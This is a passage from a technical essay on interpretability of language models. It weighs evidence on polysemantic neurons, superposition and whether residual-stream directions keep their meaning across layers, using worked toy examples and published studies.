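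These toy models are weaker evidence about neurons than they appear. The two middle dimensions of the five-concept network have no activation function, because the ReLU comes at the output. They resemble coordinates of the residual stream more than MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can also compute on concepts in superposition, but only in limited cases such as taking absolute values.

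### Polysemanticity without superposition

Neurons can mix concepts even when there is room for all of them. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts as

n₁ = 0.71(a + b)

n₂ = 0.71(a − b).

Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them completely, so a dictionary with more features than neurons would be unnecessary. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that small networks didn't settle on one concept per neuron even when they were wide enough to solve their task perfectly.

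Bricken and colleagues found another cause in the way language models train. A model with one neuron, which is either on or off, illustrates it. The model's training text contains four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token with certainty and splits its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average prediction error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, and overlapping directions can't be the cause because the model has only one neuron.

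The researchers had tried to prevent polysemanticity by making activations sparse during training. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons weren't cleanly interpretable. This counts against the objection's explanation of polysemanticity, but it doesn't support interpreting models neuron by neuron. The neuron in the example promotes two unrelated tokens whenever it fires, so reading its output vector would reveal the mixture without separating it.

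A neuron or direction may have one meaning that the researcher doesn't recognise. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic.

Superposition also assumes that concepts are directions, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with that assumption. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors steered towards one task each, but their sum steered towards an unrelated task. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show how a model ordinarily uses its directions, but they do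 make it risky to count a model's concepts by counting directions.

None of this refutes superposition. The Alignment Forum post still attributes a substantial part of polysemanticity to it and does not demonstrate the alternatives in a real model.

### Cammarata's rereading of the vision evidence

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the field's founding examples, including one of Cammarata's own. *Zoom In* had introduced superposition with a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah supposed that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of those neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

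Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, because superposition requires something to read what is stored. In the three-concept example, storing B is useless unless something later takes the dot product with B's direction. Cammarata interprets the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

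Retraining InceptionV1 produced more evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't force a network to mix unrelated things. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but applied architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the original problem, the retrained network should have had it too. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The small ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had neurons for specific cars.

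Cammarata proposes a growth process called recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily call it polysemantic.

The retraining result is strong evidence that a network of this size doesn't need superposition. It is weaker evidence about what the original network did, since a poor architecture might have led training to a solution that a better one avoids. Cammarata also attributes part of the original mess to weak interpretability tools, so some of the improvement may come from better tools. Rating the old network with the new tools would help separate the two effects. Cammarata partly did this by retraining the original architecture and following its least readable neurons, which were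 growing into what the essay calls "reasonable, adjacent territory".

"Adjacent" is a loose standard. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so recursive generalisation could explain nearly every neuron after the fact. A better test would be to use what a neuron detects early in training to predict which inputs it will respond to later. The new reading of the car-and-dog circuit also doesn't by itself explain why a different neuron responded to cat faces and car fronts.

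*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also gives contrary evidence, from an older image classifier called AlexNet. It reports that AlexNet's neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations than its principal components do, which are the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so this result supports rotating the axes, as in the example with two concepts, but doesn't show that a layer of AlexNet stores more concepts than it has neurons.

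### Linsefors's argument about MLP neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, published four days after Shone and Dunlap's post, accepts that superposition happens but doubts that it happens in neurons. She expects something like it in the residual stream of a typical transformer. She restricts the claim to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

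One of her four reasons is that the stream needs compression more, because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Turner and colleagues also think the narrow stream forces superposition, although they describe neurons as polysemantic too.

Another reason is noise. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, an earlier post that Linsefors co-wrote, works out how noise limits a network that computes in superposition. Suppose a network with D neurons per layer runs T small circuits, each d neurons wide, and at most z of them are active at once. The circuits share neurons, so the active ones leak a little signal into the inactive ones. From the second layer on, the leaked signal returns to the active circuits as noise. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the noise stays smaller than the signal only if the number of circuits is below about

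T_max = D² / (z²d²).

The number of concepts a layer can store without computing with them grows exponentially with D, while the number of circuits it can run grows only as D².

This formula still allows some computing in superposition. If every circuit had its own neurons, D/d circuits would fit, so sharing neurons multiplies the capacity by D/(z²d). For a layer of 14,336 neurons and circuits 10 neurons wide, the gain is about 14-fold when 10 circuits are active at once and disappears at about 38 active circuits. These numbers are rough, because the formula also leaves out constant factors and the construction has neither a residual stream nor gated neurons. But they show that the disagreement is about how many separate jobs a layer does on each token, since superposition among neurons increases capacity only when that number is small.

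A network could also use some of its capacity to correct errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. Her remaining reason comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents. VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than neurons, but a layer that did more jobs than it had neurons should have more. However, VPD would give the same result if it missed some of the subcomponents.

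The opposing case comes mostly from theory. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs an MLP layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of m features, so each output is on only when both features in its pair are present. The number of neurons required grows roughly as m^(2/3). For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100.

A hand-built network doesn't show that training would find such a solution. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a network that did learn the task. Hand-built designs generally use sparse weights to limit interference, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes, but the trained network used every neuron for every output. A different toy network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*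 traces the advantage to a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs. Removing the mixing made the advantage disappear.

The trained AND network shows that training can produce superposition among neurons. But taking the AND of two features requires only one step, while the noise in *Circuits in Superposition 2* builds up over several layers. I find Linsefors's position plausible for large transformers, but nobody has yet tested it decisively on one.

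Even if she is right, neurons could still be polysemantic. *Computation in superposition* presents a handmade network in which two neurons, without superposition, memorise an arbitrary number of name pairs, so they can't each stand for just one name.

### From mixed inputs to a learned dictionary

To conclude that polysemantic neurons are meaningless, one must assume that a neuron's meaning lies in the inputs that activate it. The neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated prompts is a counterexample to that assumption.

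The four-context example shows the opposite possibility, a neuron that promotes two unrelated tokens every time it fires. Both kinds of neuron would look polysemantic to someone who sorted their top passages by theme, and the evidence from 2020 to 2023 mostly doesn't distinguish between them. Neurons that add unrelated concepts at once are the serious problem for someone who wants to know what a neuron does to the model, but Shone and Dunlap found them to be rare.

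## The authors' answer, that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once

In Shone and Dunlap's opening example, a neuron in layer 28 of the Llama model adds "John" both to a text about the password cracker John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector w. This means w itself must lower the logit of "John". If, to use invented numbers, adding one unit of w lowers that logit by 0.5, an activation of −4 raises it by 2. The odds of "John" against any token whose logit the neuron doesn't change then rise by a factor of about 7.4.

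### Why an automated description leaves out "John"

The description that doesn't mention "John" comes from a database of every MLP neuron in this model. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce produced the database in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They searched chatbot conversations and web text for the passages where each neuron had its most positive activations and, separately, its most negative ones. They then gave a language model 10 to 20 of these passages at a time, with the strongly activating tokens highlighted, and it generated 25 descriptions. A second model used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

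These descriptions are good by their own standard, with an average correlation of 0.61 on 100 random neurons, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert who could revise them to improve the score. The procedure also covers both signs, so the John neuron's negative activations don't by themselves explain the omission. A more likely reason is that descriptions are scored on how well they predict where a neuron fires, and a neuron that helps to predict "John" fires on the token before the name.

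Liu and colleagues state this restriction explicitly when they instruct their describing model that a description "cannot depend on words that come after". The restriction is correct about causes, because a neuron can't react to a word the model hasn't reached. But it also prevents a description from mentioning the word the neuron is helping to predict. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. On closer inspection, it was often detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool had missed because it only looked backward.

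Passages on different topics can also have something else in common. One neuron in the last layer fired on a notice to shareholders, a bug report, a Russian chat and an Italian passage about black holes. Choi and colleagues scored one candidate description, about stability and reliability, at 0.08, and another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", at 0.86. The common element is in the input here, unlike with the John neuron, but a reader who sorted the passages by subject would have called both neurons polysemantic.

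Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content, and suggested that superposition might cause this "misfiring". The John neuron illustrates another possibility, that the same word is useful in both settings. Switching such a neuron off on the non-biblical text would help distinguish these explanations. The model's predictions should get worse if the neuron supplies a useful word, and stay as good or improve if it is misfiring.

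### What the 1% figure covers

Shone and Dunlap answer the first objection by arguing that unrelated inputs may share one output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They accept that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but they reject the conclusion that such a neuron has no meaning of its own, and so also reject the main reason for replacing neurons with learned features.

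The observation that one neuron can respond to several kinds of input is well supported. Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups of activating inputs per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may respond to more kinds of input than the rest, and some of the groups are closely related. For example, one neuron's six groups included the "#" that opens a comment in Python code and the first character of a comment line. These counts are consistent with the 1% figure, because a neuron with five kinds of input can make the same contribution for all five.

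The claim is only about concepts added at once. A gated neuron can add w in some contexts and −w in others, and the two may have little to do with each other. Such a neuron has two meanings but adds only one at a time, so it is consistent with the claim. Sometimes the two meanings are clearly related. Choi and colleagues show a neuron whose positive activations occur on mentions of the east, such as "east coast", and whose negative ones occur on places in the Pacific Northwest. The John neuron is simpler because its gate opens for only one sign. A more exact claim would be that a neuron usually has one meaning for each sign it takes when its gate is open.

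The figure also depends heavily on what counts as unrelated. Suppose 94% of contributions have one theme, 5% have two themes with an arguable connection and 1% have two with no connection. A lenient judge would count 1% as combining unrelated themes, and a strict judge would count 6%. Cammarata likewise warns that a separate estimate of how many jobs neurons have varies with what one views as "one thing".

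### What superposition would predict

If a layer stored its concepts in superposition across neurons, mixed contributions should be common. The earlier example of three concepts in two neurons shows why. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the directions that the layer has to add to the residual stream when A, B or C is present. With the same arrangement on the output side as on the input side, the neurons' output vectors are

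w₁ = p_A − 0.5p_B − 0.5p_C

w₂ = 0.87p_B − 0.87p_C.

When only B is present, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87, and the layer adds the following:

| | p_A | p_B | p_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The first neuron adds equal amounts of B and C and subtracts A, and the second adds B and subtracts C. Only their sum singles out B, so someone reading either neuron alone would see a mixture every time it fired.

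A low rate of mixed contributions is therefore evidence against this kind of storage among neurons, which Linsefors doubts for other reasons. It is stronger evidence against light superposition than against heavy. If each neuron helped store hundreds of concepts, each concept would make up a small part of the neuron's output vector, and the vector's word list would show no clear theme. A count of neurons with two clear themes would miss such neurons.

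Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, looked for concepts hidden in such vectors, partly in the same Llama model. Their method, ROTATE, takes a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a vector v that minimises

−λ log(1 + κ(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w).

Here κ(v) is the kurtosis of v's scores over the vocabulary, and cos(v, w) is the cosine of the angle between v and w. The first term favours a v with a few prominent words, the remaining terms keep v close to w, and λ sets the balance. ROTATE then masks the prominent words and starts again, 50 times per vector, so that each run finds different words. The researchers call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. When they removed a single channel from a neuron, the neuron selectively lost its response to the corresponding inputs or stopped promoting the corresponding concept.

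This result casts serious doubt on the 1% figure. Because w is fixed, a neuron adds all the channels of its output vector in the same proportions whenever it fires. If typical output vectors held several unrelated channels of similar strength, contributions would usually be mixed.

But the 50 channels don't necessarily correspond to 50 concepts. The number of channels is a setting, and masking can split one concept into several. Once the method has masked "harbour", for example, the next run may return "port". Avrahamy and colleagues report that the channels reconstruct w with a cosine above 0.95, but that alone doesn't show that the channels are real, since the search keeps all of them near w. Fifty vectors that each have a cosine of only 0.4 with w, and are otherwise unrelated to one another, also add up to a vector with a cosine of about 0.95.

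Their behavioural tests are more convincing. For 100 random neurons in each of two Llama layers, a language model wrote texts to match the description of each channel in the gate vector. These texts activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did for 71% of channels in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22, compared with 25% and 20% by chance. But the tests concern what makes a neuron fire, and Shone and Dunlap already accept that the inputs are mixed. To settle the disagreement about outputs, someone could take output vectors that Shone and Dunlap's method reads as one concept, remove the strongest channel, and check whether the remainder still pushes the model towards something unrelated.

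### Is "John" one concept?

The two facts in the opening example involve an evangelist and a piece of software. If a concept is a thing in the world, the neuron adds two concepts. It adds one only if the concept is the word itself.

That seems a fair description for a neuron this late in the model. Few layers remain after layer 28, so the neuron can mainly make "John" more likely as the next token, and that prediction is the same whichever John the text is about. In an early layer, the same contribution would be more ambiguous because later layers might use it to retrieve facts about John. Retrieving the right facts would also require information from the rest of the residual stream about which John is meant, so the neuron would be only part of the explanation.

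A word list can't settle whether a neuron adds one concept or two. The J-lens has one vector per token, so "bank" would top the list whether the neuron was adding the river sense or the loan sense. Other words on the list might help. "Shore" and "mortgage" together would suggest two concepts, while different spellings of "bank" would suggest that the neuron adds the word itself. Without such clues, a method that reads outputs as words will tend to count two concepts with the same name as one. The example is therefore good evidence that unrelated inputs can need the same output, but weaker evidence that the output is a single idea.

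### A second concept that matters only in some contexts

Suppose a neuron's output vector adds 2 to the logits of both "harbour" and "violin". In a text about ships, "harbour" and "port" start with logits of 10 and "violin" with 0, and the other tokens are negligible. When the neuron fires, the probability of "harbour" rises from 50% to 88%, and that of "violin" from about 0.002% to 0.004%. In a text about orchestras, the roles would be reversed.

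Reading the output vector reveals two unrelated concepts, but switching the neuron off in either text shows an effect on only one. Shone and Dunlap word their finding in terms of what a neuron adds to the residual stream. This standard is more demanding because it counts "violin" even when that concept has no visible effect. Measuring effects alone would make neurons seem to add fewer unrelated concepts than they do. That could matter for safety if the second concept were harmful and the test texts never included a context where it had an effect.

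The kind of effect a neuron has could also depend on how strongly it activates. A neuron adds the same direction each time, but its activation sets how much. If the kind of effect did change with strength, as with Hewitt's specially trained steering vector, a lens would not show this, because scaling a vector up leaves the order of its word list unchanged. Researchers could easily check this by setting a neuron's activation to several values within its normal range and seeing whether the effect changes in kind as well as in size.

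### When many neurons fire on every token

Even a rate of 1% per neuron can add up, because a language model uses a great many neurons at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of its neurons a model has to keep on each token, choosing the most strongly activated, to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, while the number of neurons grew about twentyfold.

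If the Llama model fell in the same range, it would need roughly 99,000 to 174,000 of its 458,752 neurons on each token. If 1% of those neurons' contributions were mixed, they would add about 1,000 to 1,700 stray concepts per token.

These stray concepts might do little harm to the model's predictions. A thousand vectors of equal length, pointing in random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, typically add up to only about half the length of one of them along any given direction, so no single stray concept would become strong. But neurons that fire together in one context are not a random selection, so their stray concepts could point the same way more often than this estimate assumes.

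The problem is clearer when a person tries to explain an output. If an explanation uses 20 neurons and each has an independent 1% chance of adding something unrelated, the chance that at least one does is 18%. With 100 neurons it is 63%. Most of these explanations would still be largely right, but someone relying on a long one should check it for mixtures, even though the average rate is low.

### When will the neuron fire?

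Neurons that fire on unrelated inputs are a practical problem for auditors even if each neuron's output promotes only one concept. The John neuron fires on text about password cracking, but it promotes "John", so an auditor who looked only at outputs would miss it when searching for neurons related to hacking. An auditor who used it to detect password cracking would get false alarms from Bible study notes.

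In their companion post on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap choose neurons using top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts, rather than relying on outputs alone. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The weaker detection results would make sense if outputs are cleaner than inputs, because steering uses only the output vector while detection depends on when the neuron fires. The classifiers' access to labelled examples could also explain them.

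The weights can also provide some information about inputs. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the descriptions of each neuron's channels into one longer description. In head-to-head comparisons, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on text that activates the neuron, including those from Choi and colleagues' method. An auditor would have a longer list of triggers for each neuron, alongside a short account of what the neuron adds.

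### Concepts that form no basis

A deeper objection is that a model's concepts may not divide its activity into separate parts. For example, a model might represent cities by two attributes, cold and coastal, each with its own axis. Oslo, which is both, might lie at (0.8, 0.6), and Miami at (−0.8, 0.6). Some later circuits might measure how far the stream points along Oslo's direction to recall facts about the city, while others might measure only cold to predict words about clothing.

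The vector (0.8, 0.6) can be written as one unit of Oslo, or as 0.8 units of cold plus 0.6 of coastal. Each description is complete, so adding them together gives twice the vector. A list of parts that sums to the vector therefore can't include Oslo, cold and coastal all at the full strengths that the later circuits measure. Even if the attributes are the real units and Oslo is just a combination of them, a circuit that stores facts about Oslo depends on that particular combination, and describing it through 50 attributes in a realistic model would be accurate but hard to follow.

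This problem affects learned dictionaries more directly than neurons. A dictionary is meant to recover the model's concepts as parts that add up to the model's activity. An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector, whatever the model's concepts are, so splitting the output into neurons requires no assumption about those concepts.

The same difficulty arises in counting the concepts in a neuron's contribution. A neuron whose output vector is (0.8, 0.6) adds one concept or two, depending on which later circuit uses the output. Its word list might contain "cold" and "coast", and a judge who didn't think of Oslo could call the words unrelated. Such errors would make the measured rate of mixtures higher than the true rate.

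A low rate also doesn't guarantee that single neurons are the right size of unit. Suppose one neuron adds 0.8 units of cold and another adds 0.6 of coastal. Each adds only one concept, but together they give the circuit for Oslo a reading of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, the full signal. Neither neuron's word list would mention Oslo, so to find that signal a researcher would have to look at what later parts of the model do with the sum. Tigges and colleagues work partly in this way, since they trace which later neurons use a neuron's output before describing its function.

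## The second objection, that representations change from layer to layer, and the answer

Two layers share a basis if a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at both. Suppose adding a vector d to the stream after layer 10 makes a model more likely to write about rivers. If layers 10 and 20 share a basis, adding d after layer 20 should have a similar effect. "Basis" here refers to the coordinates of the residual stream and is distinct from the neuron basis, which describes an MLP's activity neuron by neuron.

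If layers didn't share a basis, researchers couldn't directly compare output vectors from different layers. Neurons in layers 5 and 25 might have nearly identical output vectors but add unrelated concepts, or have output vectors at right angles but add the same concept. Grouping similar vectors therefore wouldn't find every neuron that promotes "John".

Researchers could still interpret individual neurons, because the J-lens translates each output vector into the coordinates of the final layer, where they can compare it with other output vectors. But the lens's errors would then affect every comparison.

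### The evidence for drift

A representation can appear to change between layers for three reasons. The direction for a concept may rotate, the model may stop representing one concept and start representing another, or two learned dictionaries may describe the same activity differently. Only rotation contradicts the idea that layers share a basis, and the studies that Shone and Dunlap cite for this objection mostly don't separate rotation from the other two.

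The idea that coordinates shift between layers comes in large part from failures of the logit lens, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) documented several in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On a sample text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of two other models, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. They attributed part of the problem to "representational drift", meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently.

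To measure drift, they calculated a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how the coordinates of the stream vary together across text. They then compared layers using

⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. Two coordinates with very large variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. With those removed, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew.

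This result doesn't show that any concept changed direction. Suppose two concepts each have their own axis, with variances of 4 and 1 at an early layer. If the model later uses the second concept more and the first less, the variances might become 1 and 4. The similarity is then (4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 17, or about 0.47, although neither axis has moved. Rotating both axes by 90 degrees, with the variances unchanged, would produce the same two matrices and the same similarity. The measure can also miss a rotation, since two independent concepts with equal variances have the same covariance matrix before and after it.

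The tuned lens was Belrose and colleagues' remedy. It applies a learned matrix A and a learned vector b before the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b).

They trained a separate pair, called a translator, for each layer to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens. But training rewards any map that predicts the output, including one that anticipates what later layers will compute, so A may not simply be a conversion between two sets of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer when a question required an intermediate step. The tuned lens's success is therefore ambiguous evidence of a change in coordinates.

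Belrose and colleagues also found that a translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest increase in prediction error. The increase was generally larger between layers with less similar covariances (rank correlation of −0.78). Neighbouring layers therefore seem to have much in common, at least in the directions that help predict the next token.

### Features that appear and disappear

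Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, followed learned features through GPT-2 small. They used a separate sparse autoencoder, with 24,576 features, for each of 12 layers and ran the model on 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some feature in the next layer. One chain of features related to panic continued through six layers. But more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, rising to 80% in the later layers.

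The matching depended on when features were active, not on their direction, so a feature could rotate by 90 degrees and still count as passed through. A feature with a correlation of 0.94 would count as gone. Some of the new features looked like the results of ordinary computation. A feature for Estonia, for example, was active almost only when two features in the previous layer were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. A general feature for the word "evidence" led to one for evidence in court.

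Some features that seemed to disappear might have stayed in the stream but been missing from the next layer's dictionary. To test this, Balcells and colleagues took the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to reconstruct and measured it along the missing feature's direction. They found no sign of the feature and suggested that such features might have split or merged. The result makes a simple omission unlikely, but a feature that had rotated would also not show up along its old direction, and a feature that the next SAE rebuilt from several narrower ones would leave no error to measure.

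Separate dictionaries make these possibilities hard to tell apart, and *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) adds that such dictionaries often contain redundant features. It describes an alternative, the sparse crosscoder, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that covers several layers, so researchers can use it to track features between them. It gives each feature a single activation but a separate direction at each layer. It can therefore follow a concept that rotates, without assuming that rotation is common, and the angles between a feature's directions indicate how far it has turned.

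In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single dictionary of directions on vectors from every layer. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across 10 million tokens, many features in the Pythia models were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was often active at only one. The variance of the layers at which a feature was active was about a hundred times greater over many tokens than on a single token.

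Features could switch off between layers because the direction that represents a concept rotates away from its feature's direction. Lawson and colleagues tested this by applying tuned-lens corrections before the dictionary. If the corrections undid such a rotation, features should have stayed active across more layers, but they made no obvious difference.

Another possible explanation is that the dictionary allowed only 32 active features per vector. A concept added early could remain in the stream at full strength and still drop out of the top 32 once later layers had added stronger ones. The same features are active at different layers on different tokens, which is mild evidence for shared directions, though a feature need not mean the same thing at both layers. Lawson and colleagues also found that vectors from adjacent layers were more similar in larger models. Most of the models in these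 studies are much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the results may overstate how much its representations change.

### Why a residual network could keep one set of coordinates

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a small vector d that a researcher adds before a layer changes the stream after it by approximately

(I + C)d.

Here I is the identity matrix, and C describes the layer's response to d. If the layer doesn't respond, d passes through unchanged. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the tuned lens in the same form, as the identity plus a learned correction. Belrose and colleagues also started training each translator from the identity.

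A two-dimensional stream is enough to show the difference between a small correction and a rotation. Let (1, 0) represent "sea" and (0, 1) represent "law". In one model, C has rows (0.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0), while in another the layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

| Vector before the layer | After a small correction | After a 90-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| sea, (1, 0) | (1.1, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
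| law, (0, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The small correction turns "sea" by about 10 degrees and "law" by about 6, so a later layer that used the old axes would still recognise both. After the rotation, it would mistake "sea" for "law".

A residual layer can perform this rotation, but only by adding (−1, 1) to the vector for "sea", which removes the old direction and writes a new one. That addition is 1.41 times as long as the vector itself. The layer would have to do this for every concept whose coordinates changed, and it isn't clear why training would favor this.

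Small rotations require much smaller additions, and they can accumulate. Turning a vector by 3 degrees requires an addition only about 5% as long as the vector. If thirty layers each turned it by 3 degrees, the total would be 90 degrees if the turns were all in the same plane, but only about 16 degrees if they were in unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream. Similarity between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that layers 5 and 25 are similar, and a good test of a shared basis has to compare layers that are far apart.

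### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers share a basis by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They report that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and conclude in their companion post that neurons "write in an approximately fixed basis across layers". The basis may still drift somewhat, and a moved output may mean something else in some layers.

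One might object that moving an output forward changes very little, because the stream carries it forward anyway. But when the output starts at layer 5 instead of layer 20, layers 6 to 20 also have a chance to respond. For a given prompt, let M be the map from the stream after layer 5 to the stream after layer 20, and let N be the map from there to the final layer. If w is small enough for these linear maps to hold, its final effect is NMw when added after layer 5 and Nw when added after layer 20. The difference is

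N(M − I)w.

If the effect persists after the move, the fifteen layers in between made little difference to it, even though they could have rotated or cancelled w. Moving an output to an earlier layer is a different test, because it exposes the output to layers that come before its neuron and never normally receive it.

Yet an output could keep its effect for two reasons. All the layers might use the same direction for the same concept, as a shared basis requires. Or the layers in between might make little use of w, so that it reaches the unembedding unchanged. In that case, the neuron would push the model towards the same words from any layer, even if no two layers used w in the same way.

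The possibility that layers ignore w is serious. Elie found that when a researcher nudges the stream, the nudge affects the current token's output mostly by travelling straight down the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's MLPs don't especially amplify neurons' outputs, which also supports this possibility.

A stricter experiment could separate the two explanations. A researcher could add w after layer 5 and subtract it after layer 10, leaving only the change that layers 6 to 10 made in response, and then repeat this with layers 16 to 20. If both groups of layers responded to w with related concepts, they would be using the direction in similar ways, not just passing it along.

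The test also needs baselines. One is a random vector, which would also keep much of its effect over short distances because a near-identity map changes every vector only a little. If random vectors did as well as neurons over long distances, the stream as a whole would appear to have stable coordinates. If neurons did better, their output directions would be unusually stable. Either result would help researchers compare neurons, but only the first would support a basis shared by everything in the stream. Another useful baseline is the agreement between two unrelated neurons, because a lens that returned the same common words for many vectors would make any pair look similar.

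An output's strength can also change from layer to layer even if its meaning doesn't. Lawson and colleagues confirmed that the residual stream gets longer with depth, and each layer normalises the stream before using it. If the stream's length grows from 10 to 100, an output of length 1 shrinks from 10% to 1% of what a layer receives. Someone who used the output as a steering vector in a later layer might need to scale it up, even if it still promoted the same concept.

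### Evidence that can hide a rotation

Agreement between J-lens readouts is weaker evidence for a shared basis than agreement between measured effects. Suppose that in half of all contexts the later layers rotate the stream by 60 degrees one way, and in the other half by 60 degrees the other way. In two dimensions, the average of these maps is

½R(60°) + ½R(−60°) = ½I.

The averaged map keeps every direction unchanged but halves its strength, although each actual context turns the direction by 60 degrees. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that a Jacobian is accurate only near the activation where it is computed. It also shows that the directions an averaged Jacobian stretches most can differ greatly from those the individual Jacobians stretch most. Moving an output within real prompts and measuring how the predictions change avoids this problem, because the model's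 own layers process the vector.

The blocks of similar layers that Gurnee and colleagues and Elie found are not evidence of shared coordinates either. Both used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, to compare layers. For each layer, CKA takes the J-lens vectors V, subtracts their average, and builds a table of the dot products between every pair:

K = VVᵀ.

The score is the cosine between two such tables. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two layers can score 1 while using completely different coordinates. Elie reports scores of around 0.5 to 0.7 even between different models at matching depths, although separately trained models have no coordinates in common. A high score therefore shows that two layers arrange words similarly in relation to each other, but it doesn't show that "river" has the same direction in both.

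### Content that words don't express

Word lists can at best show that layers share a basis for content that words express, and such content accounts for only a small part of the variance in Claude's activations. A model could represent "river" in the same direction at every layer while the direction for verb tense, or for the number of open brackets, changed between layers. The readouts for "river" would agree at every layer, but a researcher who compared neurons that handle brackets across layers would still get the wrong answer.

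A researcher could check this with a probe, by training a classifier for past tense on the stream at layer 10 and applying it unchanged at layer 20. If the classifier still worked, that would be evidence that the two layers share a direction for something the J-lens mostly misses. Belrose and colleagues' transfer results are loosely similar, but they concern next-token prediction.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the readouts are noisy in early layers and collapse towards the model's output in the last ones. That leaves a usable range of about 38 to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be about 17 layers in a 32-layer model. In earlier layers, two readouts might disagree even though the direction had kept its meaning, so measured effects matter most there.

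### How drift and a fixed basis can both be true

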